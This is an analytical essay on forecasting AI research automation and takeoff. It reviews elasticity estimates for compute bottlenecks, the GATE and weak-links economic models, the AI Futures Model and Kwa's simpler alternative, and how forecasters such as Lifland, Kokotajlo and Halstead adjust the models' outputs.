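The economists Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. Their data had 27 observations, each covering one company (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek) in one year between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated the number of employees, average pay, chip rental prices and research compute. They then measured how much compute per employee rose as pay rose relative to the price of compute.

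The elasticity of substitution is 2.58 when the input is compute itself, well into the range where labour and compute can replace each other. As compute became much cheaper relative to staff, companies bought so much more of it that staff made up a falling share of their spending.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. Chips had become cheaper, but models had grown so much that the price of each such experiment rose faster than pay. Companies still spent a falling share of their money on staff and a growing share on experiments, even though experiments were becoming relatively more expensive. This pattern is typical of inputs that cannot replace each other. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, which is best read as close to zero because a true elasticity cannot be negative.

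The same companies' spending can imply either that labour can replace compute without limit or that it can hardly replace compute at all, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

In Whitfill and Wu's theory, an elasticity below 1 means that AI software can improve explosively on a fixed supply of chips only if new ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve. If ideas did become easier to find, human researchers could eventually produce an explosion without AI, which they consider fairly implausible.

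Both estimates are uncertain because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The second version explains 98% of the variation in compute per employee, but this is partly because they calculated research compute from training compute and then used training compute to help explain it.

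The estimate of 2.58 is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. In one check, a different method reduced it to 0.89, although the paper describes the results of all its checks as qualitatively similar. An elasticity below 1 means that the pace has a ceiling. With equal weights, though, an elasticity of 0.89 puts that ceiling at more than 300 times the starting pace, so a company might not notice it for a long time.

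Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure the elasticity. A trial could give comparable research teams different amounts of compute and AI labour to measure how far extra labour makes up for less compute. To decide between the two estimates, it would also have to test whether results from small experiments hold in the largest models. If they do, total compute is the right input, and the higher estimate is more relevant. Epoch AI's example of a network design whose advantage grew with scale suggests a mixed answer. A small experiment would have picked the better design but greatly underestimated its value.

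*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) says the evidence is mixed on whether compute will limit progress, and that it is unclear whether experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. It is more optimistic about returns to research, citing estimates by Ho and Whitfill of 1.2 to 1.9, all above the 1 needed for progress to accelerate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists other potential shortages, including data and the compute needed to train new models or run AI researchers. An AI company has to divide its chips between these uses, so running more AI researchers can leave fewer chips for experiments.

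Another rough check comes from METR, whose best guess was that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. An exponent of −1 would cap the speedup from AI at a factor of 2. AI's part of the gain would almost reach that cap, so such a strict limit looks unlikely. But any growth in Anthropic's compute would have raised the cap, and a gain of this size is consistent with an exponent of either −0.4 or 0.

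### Adjustment costs in Epoch AI's GATE model

Companies can get more compute over several years by building chip factories and data centres, but there is a limit to how fast they can build. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the world economy, represents this limit with adjustment costs, which make rapid expansion of compute and other equipment more expensive. These costs slow the model's feedback loop, in which investment buys compute and better software, these allow AI to automate more tasks, and the resulting growth pays for further investment.

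In a common version of this rule, the extra cost rises with the square of the amount built in a year. Building 100 units in one year therefore adds twice as much extra cost as building 50 a year for two years. Investors spread the work out to save money, so compute grows more slowly even though the model has no fixed construction time. The delay is longest when the economy would otherwise expand very quickly, as it might when AI is about to automate a large share of work.

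GATE's users can change the size of these costs and most other assumptions, so the model gives no single forecast. They can also include land or natural resources, which would still limit growth after AI had automated all labour.

In the standard version of GATE, an idealised planner who knows the future invests to maximise people's consumption over time. Real investors don't know how much compute automation will require. In an optional part of the model, investors start out uncertain about this and learn from results. Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to reduce investment and slow automation. Without that option, compute in the model will probably grow faster than cautious investors would fund. GATE also leaves out the supply of data and treats work as a fixed list of tasks, although automation may create new tasks that only people can do.

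### Weak links in the wider economy

The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti expect unautomated tasks to hold back growth for decades. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the economy as a long list of tasks, all of them essential. Machines take over a task when they can do it more cheaply than people. Total output depends heavily on the scarcest tasks, or weak links, no matter how productive machines become at the rest.

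Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. This corresponds to an exponent of about −2.3, which makes unautomated tasks a much tighter bottleneck than Davidson's −0.5 does. A review of earlier research found an average elasticity between labour and capital of 0.3, and more recent studies found 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than the one between labour and capital, because the latter also includes firms' ability to respond to high wages by automating more tasks.

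They also point to the history of computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, but the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen.

If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, output would grow by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. This is the CES ceiling in another form. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so with σ at 0.3, unlimited software would add less than 1% to output. Jones and Tonetti put the tasks that remote workers could do at a third of the economy, so unlimited cognitive labour would add less than a fifth. These results depend heavily on the elasticity, and with σ at 0.75, unlimited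 cognitive labour would more than triple output.

Growth can continue for longer if machines keep taking over new tasks. To estimate how quickly this has happened, Jones and Tonetti had OpenAI's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. On average, they took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. From this rate and official productivity statistics, Jones and Tonetti calculated that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs.

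That figure depends heavily on a language model's reading of economic history. In one of Jones and Tonetti's checks, halving the automation rate reduces the 3.6 points to 0.1. They describe their numbers as preliminary, and some have already changed. The February abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) put the gap between machines and people at 5 points or more, while the March version put it at 3 or more across all the industries they studied.

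Jones and Tonetti use these estimates to simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern in private business, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without the acceleration. If machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes would then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

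In the private-business simulation, it makes almost no difference for 75 years whether machines can eventually do everything or 3% of tasks always need people. By Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula, growth eventually explodes if machines take over more than about 1.75% of the remaining human tasks each year. They estimate the rate at 1.7%, so a small error could change the long-run conclusion, though it would hardly affect growth in the next few decades.

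The assumed pace of automation is at least as important as weak links in explaining the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers, although *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap to weak links. If machines kept taking over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, halving the number of remaining tasks would take about 41 years. Even at the computer industry's rate of 4.2%, it would take more than 16 years. The rate rises over time in the simulations, but someone who expects AI to do all remote work by the 2030s is assuming a much faster rate from the start.

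Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes this criticism after a talk by Jones. In the fastest scenario of the version discussed there, growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, largely because they think automation will happen earlier than Jones assumes.

An elasticity of 0.3 probably doesn't apply to AI research. With equal weights for labour and compute, it would mean that unlimited labour could speed up research by only about 35%. METR's best guess for the speed-up at Anthropic is well above 35%, though the low end of its range is not. An AI company also doesn't have to automate the tasks that Jones and Tonetti consider hardest, such as running a kindergarten class or rewiring a renovated building. AI could therefore improve very quickly while the economy grew slowly, which is why Davidson's 2023 report treated the takeoff of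 AI's abilities separately from that of its effects.

Weak links may also delay the benefits of AI more than the dangers. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that much faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, but that damaging a single link can cause great harm. Someone could use an AI that was superhuman only at software engineering to hack the financial system, long before AI could do most other jobs.

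## The AI Futures Model: replacing guessed delays with modelled constraints

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both of its AI 2027 models with a single model that runs from the present day to superintelligence. The new model calculates the speed of research from the available coders, computing power and judgement, instead of adding up guessed gaps. It uses the same kind of production function as Davidson's. Most delays therefore result from the calculation. If chips run short or ideas get harder to find, progress slows by an amount that depends on everything else in the simulation run.

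### Three stages

The forecasters begin with METR's time-horizon trend. They guess the length of task an AI must be able to complete to count as an automated coder, then convert that length into effective compute. The model calculates when the leading company will have that much. The date depends on how fast the company adds chips and staff, and on how much AI speeds up its software research before then.

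During the second stage, AI's research taste improves until it matches that of the company's best researcher and the company no longer needs human researchers. The AI Futures Project calls such an AI a superhuman AI researcher. AI 2027 used the same term but also required the AI to be 30 times faster and 30 times as numerous, so the milestone is now easier to reach. This stage is short if the automated coder already has good taste, if taste improves quickly, or if automated coding speeds up research a lot despite the limited supply of chips for experiments.

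In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. The forecasters track when the AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and when it becomes superintelligent. The model estimates skill at everything else from skill at AI research, and the forecasters describe this conversion as very rough.

### How coding turns into software progress

In the model, the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Extra work on automated tasks does little to make up for a shortage of work on tasks that AI can't yet do. Adding coders also brings diminishing returns, so 100 times as much coding labour is equivalent to a team that works ten times faster.

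The model then combines coding labour with computing power for experiments. The median exponent is −0.155, which implies a ceiling on the speed-up from adding coding labour alone. The forecasters are very unsure where that ceiling lies, and their 90% interval for it runs from 2-fold to about 200-fold.

Multiplying the flow of experiments by research taste gives total research effort, R, which improves software efficiency, S:

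dS/dt = R × S^(1 − β)

The growth rate of software efficiency is therefore R/S^β, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In Lifland's median case, β is 0.315. At that value, making software ten times as efficient roughly doubles the effort needed to keep improving it at the same rate.

AI raises the company's average research taste by replacing the researchers it surpasses. The average rises slowly at first, while AI surpasses only the weakest researchers, and faster once it has surpassed most of them.

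### Whether self-improvement accelerates

Once AI does all the research, better coding matters less and less because experiments are the bottleneck. The fastest takeoffs in the model come from research taste. Better taste produces better software, which produces AI with better taste. These takeoffs depend on whether each doubling of AI's contribution takes less time than the one before.

In Lifland's median case, a doubling of taste requires about 16 times as much effective compute. If all of that comes from software, β makes further improvement about 2.4 times as hard. The company has only twice the effort to apply, so the next doubling takes 20% longer. In the AI 2027 takeoff model, each doubling took only about 0.7 times as long as the last. If the first doubling took a year and these ratios held, ten doublings would take about 26 years in Lifland's median case and a little over three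 in the AI 2027 model.

Takeoffs in the new model are much shorter than 26 years because it also includes growth in computing power, which the AI 2027 takeoff model left out. With Lifland's inputs, 26% of simulation runs go from automated coder to superintelligence in less than a year, and 43% in less than three years. In 38% of runs, improvements in research taste alone are enough to make each doubling faster than the last. In the slowest runs, self-improvement peters out and superintelligence comes only after more chips are available.

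The old ratio came from a guess about a single gap. The forecasters based the new one on how quickly AI had passed through the human range on a variety of measures. But the median case is close to the point where successive doublings would get faster instead of slower. In August 2026, after seeing preliminary results from a test of research taste, Lifland estimated that AI's taste improves about a tenth faster than he had previously assumed. He also raised his estimate of how much better top researchers are than median ones from 3.7 times to 4 times. By the same formula, those two changes alone would mean that each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, instead of 20%.

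### Where the five extra years came from

With Lifland's median inputs and an accelerating time-horizon trend, the simpler AI 2027 timelines model put the arrival of the superhuman coder in January 2027. The new model puts it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project divided the difference of about five years roughly as follows.

| Change | Later by about |
|---|---|
| New estimates of the time-horizon trend and other inputs | 1 year |
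| Less help from AI before coding is automated | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of this comes from 80% time horizons having grown more slowly than the forecasters expected. Even that may be too high, because the comparison ignores 50% time horizons, on which one recent model, Claude Opus 4.5, had done well.

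The largest item, two years, has two causes. One is that the old model assumed ideas did not get harder to find, which the forecasters had not realised they were assuming. Suppose a company's research effort already doubles every year, and AI then permanently doubles it again. The company now has the effort it would otherwise have had a year later, so it can reach any software goal at most a year early. The old model assumed that the extra effort would permanently double the pace of progress, so the company would reach a goal ten years away five years early.

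The other cause is that AI between today's level and the superhuman coder helps much less in the new model. About half of that reduction comes from fixing the bug that titotal's critique exposed, and the rest from a more pessimistic view of how useful partly capable AI is.

The old model had also treated software progress as the product of labour alone. Adding experiment compute moved the date a year later, although Kokotajlo and Lifland had discussed shortages of it at length in their takeoff forecast. By contrast, the old model already included a slowdown in the growth of computing power and staff, and the forecasters now expect a stronger one.

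These corrections are much larger than Lifland's residual gap of 5.5 months in AI 2027. The biggest delays came from mistakes and omissions in the equations, which a longer list of missing skills would not have revealed.

The correction is smaller when measured against the version of the old model without an accelerating time-horizon trend. In that version, the superhuman coder arrives in September 2028, and the difference falls to 3.25 years. The choice between a steady and an accelerating trend has an even larger effect in the new model.

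### The parameter that moves the date by 21 years

The model has a parameter for how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. At 1, every doubling takes the same amount of progress. Below 1, doublings get easier and the time horizon eventually becomes infinite.

The parameter matters so much because an automated coder may need a very long time horizon. In February 2026 one forecaster's median estimate of the required horizon was 125 years of work, about 18 doublings from one hour. If every doubling takes six months, all 18 take nine years. If the first takes six months and each later one takes 5% less time than the one before, they take six years. With a 10% reduction each time, they take a little over four.

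Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, found that this parameter alone could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) pointed out that there is little data for setting the parameter. All of METR's tasks are also self-contained, while most human projects that last months involve other people, so it is unclear what an AI with a three-year time horizon could do.

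Kokotajlo was aware of the problem. With his own inputs, the forecast date for the automated coder was 2029 with an accelerating trend and 2034 with a steady one. If the steady trend instead followed the faster pace seen since 2024, doubling about every four months, the date was 2030. He still preferred an accelerating trend because of the infinite-horizon argument that the AI Futures Project had made in reply to titotal.

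### Kwa's simpler model

Kwa responded by building a model without time horizons. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and took about 15 hours to build and write up. Its central equation is:

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is human labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. As in Davidson's 2023 model, people concentrate on the tasks that remain, so the equation divides L by 1 − f. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and computing power. As effective compute grows, f follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it.

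Kwa's main assumptions are:

- AI could do 25% to 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026, when software efficiency was growing fivefold a year.
- The number of staff doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year.
- Computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. Its growth then falls gradually, from doubling each year in 2030 to 25% a year in 2058.
- Raising f from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute.

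The median simulation reaches 99% automation of AI research in 2032. In a hand calculation using values from the middle of Kwa's ranges, going from 37.5% automation to 99% takes about two million times as much effective compute. If computing power and software efficiency together keep growing 13-fold a year, that takes 5.7 years, until late 2031. The simulation's date is only slightly later, which suggests that the speedup from automation roughly cancels out the slowdown from new ideas getting harder to find and computing power growing more slowly.

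AI's contribution to labour has little effect on the forecast date. With the middle values, the exponent on labour, α, is about 0.21, so 100 times as much labour raises research output only about 2.6-fold. Output depends mostly on computing power. In Kwa's tests, the date was most sensitive to how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much extra effective compute it takes to automate more tasks. Both had to be near their pessimistic extremes to push 99% automation past 2036.

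Kwa deliberately made the model conservative by ruling out full automation, an accelerating time-horizon trend and any substitution between tasks. It also does not model research taste separately, so it does not estimate how long AI takes to go from automating research to superintelligence. If superhuman taste makes research far more efficient, takeoff could be faster than the model implies. Like the AI Futures Model, it leaves out feedback from a growing economy. Kwa thought the model could not be tested on data from before 2026, because AI had automated so little research before 2025.

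The results led Kwa to argue that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless AI progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it down. A wall might mean slower growth in chips and staff from about 2030, while companies find no new designs and nothing new worth scaling up. A delay from an unforeseen difficulty would look much the same. Because Kwa treats a wall as an exception, the model excludes the least predictable delays, and its narrow range of dates reflects uncertainty only about the eight inputs.

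One of the AI Futures forecasters similarly objected that the model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation arriving before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall view was more uncertain than the model's output.

They disagreed more about what should replace time horizons. Kwa thought estimates of uplift would narrow the range much further. The forecaster replied that nobody had good evidence about current uplift or its trend. Kwa countered that even rough guesses were informative. If AI could do at most 20% of the tasks at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, continuing along the same curve would bring 95% automation at a time horizon of about 14 years, far below the forecaster's median of 125 years. They agreed that uplift might be the better guide by the end of 2026.

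### Locating the automated coder by uplift and revenue

The AI Futures Project made that change in August. Kokotajlo had already moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), three months after publishing the model. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that it was unclear what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They kept the time-horizon method but added two others, and gave the most weight to coding uplift.

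They explain the idea with a simple calculation. An uplift of 1 means that AI provides no help, so the calculation tracks the gain, which is uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coders twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that the gain was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. This puts the automated coder's arrival in May 2028.

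Changing one number at a time shows which ones matter most.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Uplift needed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |

The last row uses the full model's median for the uplift needed. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think this median is a little too high, because the model doesn't account for the possibility that AI will do some coding tasks in less efficient ways than people do, but using it adds less than four months. In December, Kokotajlo had wondered whether an automated coder needed an 80% time horizon of one month or 100 years, a difference of about ten doublings.

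Current uplift is harder to estimate. A METR study found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 times. Kokotajlo's estimate is 2, between these figures. He also took into account a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that AI sped up research labour as a whole by a factor of 1.7.

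The five-month doubling time relies partly on the same staff surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, implying that the gain doubled about every two months. Correcting for the unusual strength of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's newest model at the time, lengthens the doubling time to about three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose a slower pace partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought the gain was growing more slowly. Lifland and colleagues argue that staff who overestimate their uplift may still report the trend correctly, provided the bias is not growing. This is true if staff exaggerate the gain by the same factor each time, but if growing enthusiasm made them exaggerate more, the doubling time would look too short.

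The revenue method relates the leading AI company's annual revenue to AI's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. The forecasters guess the company's annual revenue when it first has an automated coder, find the corresponding score, and use the model to calculate when AI will reach it. A slowdown in building data centres would therefore delay the forecast date, but it would have no effect if they simply projected revenue forward by year. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. The forecasters tried to allow for these factors by assuming that revenue grows five- to sevenfold a year, instead of Anthropic's recent tenfold.

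All three methods gave similar dates, which surprised the forecasters and made them somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts, because the methods differ only in how they locate the automated coder and share the rest of the model, including its assumptions about computing power and software progress. The forecasters also acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried to choose inputs before looking at the results, but Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's output when he chose his uplift estimates.

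### The last coding tasks

The three-number calculation assumes that the gain keeps doubling at a steady pace until coding is fully automated. In the full model, whether it does depends on how hard the remaining tasks are. AI might master nearly all coding tasks at about the same level of ability, or there might be a long tail of tasks it cannot do until much later.

Coding tasks substitute poorly for one another, so this tail holds back the whole project. If AI has unlimited capacity for the tasks it can do, then under the model's rule, automating 90% of tasks multiplies coding labour by about 32, and automating 99% multiplies it by 1,000. A company stuck at 90% therefore misses the further 32-fold increase it would get from reaching 99%.

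The curve for the share of coding tasks automated would level off at 105% if the share could exceed 100%. This ensures that AI reaches 100% at a finite level of ability. With a limit of exactly 100%, people would always do some coding tasks better than AI, which the forecasters consider unrealistic. Kwa called 105% somewhat arbitrary and used a 100% limit in his own model.

The choice of limit strongly affects how hard the final tasks are. Going from 90% to 100% takes about two-thirds as much progress, measured in log effective compute, as going from 50% to 90%. If the limit were 101%, the same step would take nearly 20% more progress than going from 50% to 90%.

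The tail partly replaces the residual gap in AI 2027, because it delays the automated coder even after AI can do almost everything on the list. But a forecaster can now connect the delay to evidence. If uplift stops growing while AI keeps improving on benchmarks, the tail is probably longer than expected. Until then, today's uplift is weak evidence about the final tasks, which are at the end of the curve furthest from the data.

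### Time to train a new model

Until August, the model assumed that a company could benefit from every software improvement immediately. Lifland and colleagues now simulate the leading AI's training run, so an improvement raises the AI's abilities only after the company has used it in training. This makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Kokotajlo had said in December that he wanted to think more about steps that must happen one after another, because the model treated experiment compute as the main bottleneck. The forecasters acknowledge that the model may have other such omissions.

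In Forethought's analysis, retraining makes takeoff take longer but does not stop it from accelerating, because a company can use better software to shorten its training runs. If software becomes 16 times as efficient, the company can train an AI with 16 times the effective compute in 100 days, or one with 4 times the effective compute in 25 days.

Suppose the first training run takes 100 days and each later run takes a third less time than the one before. Then even an endless series of runs would take only 300 days in total. If every run takes 100 days, however, the company can train fewer than four new models a year, however fast its AI researchers work. Training time therefore sets a minimum length for takeoff, even when it cannot prevent takeoff. That minimum depends on how much of each software gain the company uses to shorten runs instead of making the models more capable.

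### Beyond AI research

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) objects to a different part of the model, which treats the step from automating AI research to matching top experts in every field as one more research milestone. People who expect that step to take much longer usually think it depends on things outside AI research, such as collecting data in other fields. If they are right, faster AI research would produce the superhuman researcher sooner but might do little to speed up later progress.

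Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but has not tried to estimate how long it would last. The AI Futures Model cannot be used to settle the question either, because it converts research ability into general ability by a rough rule. Forecasters would have to add a long wait for data as a separate delay, much like the gaps that the model replaced.

The model's constraints on AI research may be too tight. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's investigation of Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of about 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The forecasters looked for the mistake but could not reach a firm conclusion. Tadepalli thinks that more computing power for experiments is a likely driver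 of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, the model may have underestimated AI's help by less than it appears. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot easily check.

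## Adjustments made after the model has run

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead each run the AI Futures Model with their own estimates of the inputs, then use their judgement to adjust the output into a final forecast. Lifland and Jurkovic did the same with the AI 2027 timelines model.

| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Model's output | Final view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | December 2028 | 2030 |
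| Jurkovic, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2027 | 2028 |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Same median, wider range |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated coder | Near the middle of 2028 | One month earlier, slightly narrower range |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | 70% by January 2030, nearly 90% by January 2035 | 60% and 80% |

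### Lifland's shifts

Lifland's first shift had several purposes. According to Lifland and Jurkovic, the final forecasts also took account of influences the model ignored, such as geopolitics and the economy. In December 2025, Lifland described the shift mainly as an instinct to allow for unknown unknowns. He was glad he had made it, because 2030 now looked more accurate to him than the model's date.

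The AI Futures Project reports that he then shifted the new model's output too, moving his median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He did this mainly because the model might have unnoticed limitations or mistakes, and because a shortage of suitable data might slow progress more than the model allowed for.

Lifland wanted a smaller allowance for unknown faults than in April because the team had tested the new model and thought it through much more carefully, making simple bugs and basic conceptual errors less likely. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance of a hidden fault that would delay the date by three years, which gives an expected delay of 18 months. If testing reduces the chance to 25%, the expected delay falls to nine months. However, testing is better at finding bugs than at finding factors that nobody thought to include in the model.

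December's total shift, a little over a year and a half, was not clearly smaller than April's, which was one to two years depending on which part of 2030 he had in mind. But the December total also covers data, and it was probably smaller as a share of the remaining wait. It lengthened the wait by about a third, compared with about 40% in April if he meant the middle of 2030.

### Which way unknown faults point

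An unnoticed fault in a model can make its forecast too early or too late, so allowing for such faults doesn't have to change the date. Lifland's later dates make sense if modellers overlook requirements more often than they overlook shortcuts.

The corrections to the new model in its first eight months support him. Nine days after publishing it, the AI Futures Project fixed an error in its comparison with the old model. The fix made the new model's superhuman coder arrive slightly later and its takeoff slightly slower. In August 2026 the project added the time needed to train new AI models, which slowed takeoff again.

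The AI Futures Project also removed an approximation that had become less accurate as AI improved. The model estimates how much progress an automated coder requires by comparing past gains in ability with past growth in effective compute. It had calculated that growth as if AI were not yet helping researchers, which underestimated how much effective compute had gone into each gain. As a result, it also underestimated how much further gains would need and predicted the automated coder too early.

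These are only three corrections, and the number of remaining faults is unknown. Evidence from Anthropic in November 2026 suggests an error in the opposite direction, since AI seemed to be speeding up research more than was likely under the model. Shifting the date later is therefore reasonable, but the case for it is not strong enough to determine how much later.

### Data and alignment

The model assumes that improvements in data keep pace with improvements in algorithms. Lifland thought data could be more or less of a bottleneck than that. He guessed that modelling it properly would make the date a little later, at least if AI companies cannot rely fully on synthetic (AI-generated) training data.

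One commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) argued that much recent progress came from replacing ordinary web text with material that experts wrote for training, such as mathematical proofs with every intermediate step included. Companies can make that switch only once, and the commenter cited an estimate that they were already spending billions of dollars on such material. If this is right, recent trends overstate how fast AI will improve later.

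Another commenter pointed to a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Entrants had made training about 25 times faster in under two years, though the commenter thought the gains might be slowing. The speedup shows that algorithms can improve a lot without better data, but it is weaker evidence about long programming projects, where examples of experts planning and correcting months of work may be scarce.

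Halstead worried about a different bottleneck, "epistemics and alignment", or whether an AI's judgement is sound and whether it does what its users want. A company still needs its engineers if somebody has to check everything the AI produces. The trend in coding uplift already reflects this problem to some extent, because unreliable AI has saved engineers less time. The remaining risk is that technical skill will keep improving quickly while trustworthiness improves slowly, and that more skill cannot make up for too little trustworthiness.

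Kokotajlo's simple uplift calculation uses about 4.25 doublings of five months each. If trustworthiness became the limit after two doublings, and each later doubling took ten months instead of five, the automated coder would arrive about 11 months later. The trend would show no sign of slowing before the limit took effect.

### Kokotajlo's wider range

In December 2025 Kokotajlo left his median unchanged and widened the distribution in both directions. He gave a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that human-level AI still won't exist in 2050, both somewhat higher than the model's output.

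His reasons conflicted. He had a strong intuition that an automated coder was no more than five years away, and his intuitions about AI had been fairly good over the previous decade. He also had private information that pointed to an earlier date. But he thought his intuitions were probably wrong where they clashed with the model, and he wanted to err on the side of caution, which for him meant a later date.

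Widening the range makes sense for a forecaster who distrusts the model but does not know which way it is wrong. Lifland's shift also reflects a view about which way the model is wrong, so the two forecasters can agree that it is unreliable and still adjust its results differently.

### Do three methods count as three?

By August 2026 Kokotajlo trusted the model more, because he had got almost the same date from time horizons, coding uplift and revenue, even though he had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would produce. He therefore slightly narrowed his distribution.

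He also moved the date one month earlier because of a fourth method, which compares real events with the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario puts the automated coder at the start of 2027, 21 months after its publication. If real progress runs at 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder arrives after 28 months, in mid-2027. At 60%, it arrives after 35 months, in early 2028.

The first three methods share most of the model, and each requires Kokotajlo to guess how long a task an automated coder could do, how much uplift it would provide, or how much revenue its owner would have. Someone who feels that automated coding is close may guess low on all three. For example, the AI Futures Project says that Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The fourth method depends on a scenario he helped write.

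Extra methods add much less value when they share errors. Suppose each method's date has an error with a standard deviation of two years. Averaging three methods reduces this to about 1.2 years if their errors are independent, but only to about 1.8 years if the correlation between any two errors is 0.7. Shared errors also make close agreement less surprising, because whatever makes one method wrong tends to make the others wrong in the same direction.

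The methods don't share all their weaknesses. Readers of the August update, for example, objected that an AI company's revenue could rise without AI becoming more capable, because customers were running trials or suppliers were financing purchases. Such a rise would not affect a time-horizon measurement. So Kokotajlo's small increase in confidence is defensible, but treating the result as three independent confirmations would not be.

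Differences between forecasters suggest that inputs matter more than method. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030, although both used the same equations. The AI Futures Project said in August that its forecasts had changed little. One reader of the project's update found the divergence odd and asked whether the two were failing to persuade each other. A better test of the methods would have different people estimate the inputs for each method, without seeing the others' estimates.

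### Halstead's rules

Halstead published a first set of forecasts in August 2026, with an unusually precise account of the adjustments. The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead found this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%.

The change moves about ten percentage points of probability from before 2030 to after 2034, leaving about 20 points in between, and so roughly doubles the chance of a very long wait. Some of Halstead's considerations favored earlier dates, including higher expected spending on AI infrastructure. In preliminary results from a test by P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, which suggested that human-level coding might be closer too. The possible alignment bottleneck and other unknowns outweighed these considerations.

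One way to judge the size of Halstead's cut is to treat it as a mixture of two forecasts. A forecaster would get the same figures by giving the model 80% of the weight and the other 20% to a slower view, with only a 20% chance of an automated coder by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2035. The calculation is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60% for 2030, and 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% for 2035. Other mixtures give the same totals, and Halstead did not present the cut this way. But treating it as a mixture lets people debate how likely the model is to be badly wrong, and what would happen if it were, instead of a vague feeling that it is overconfident.

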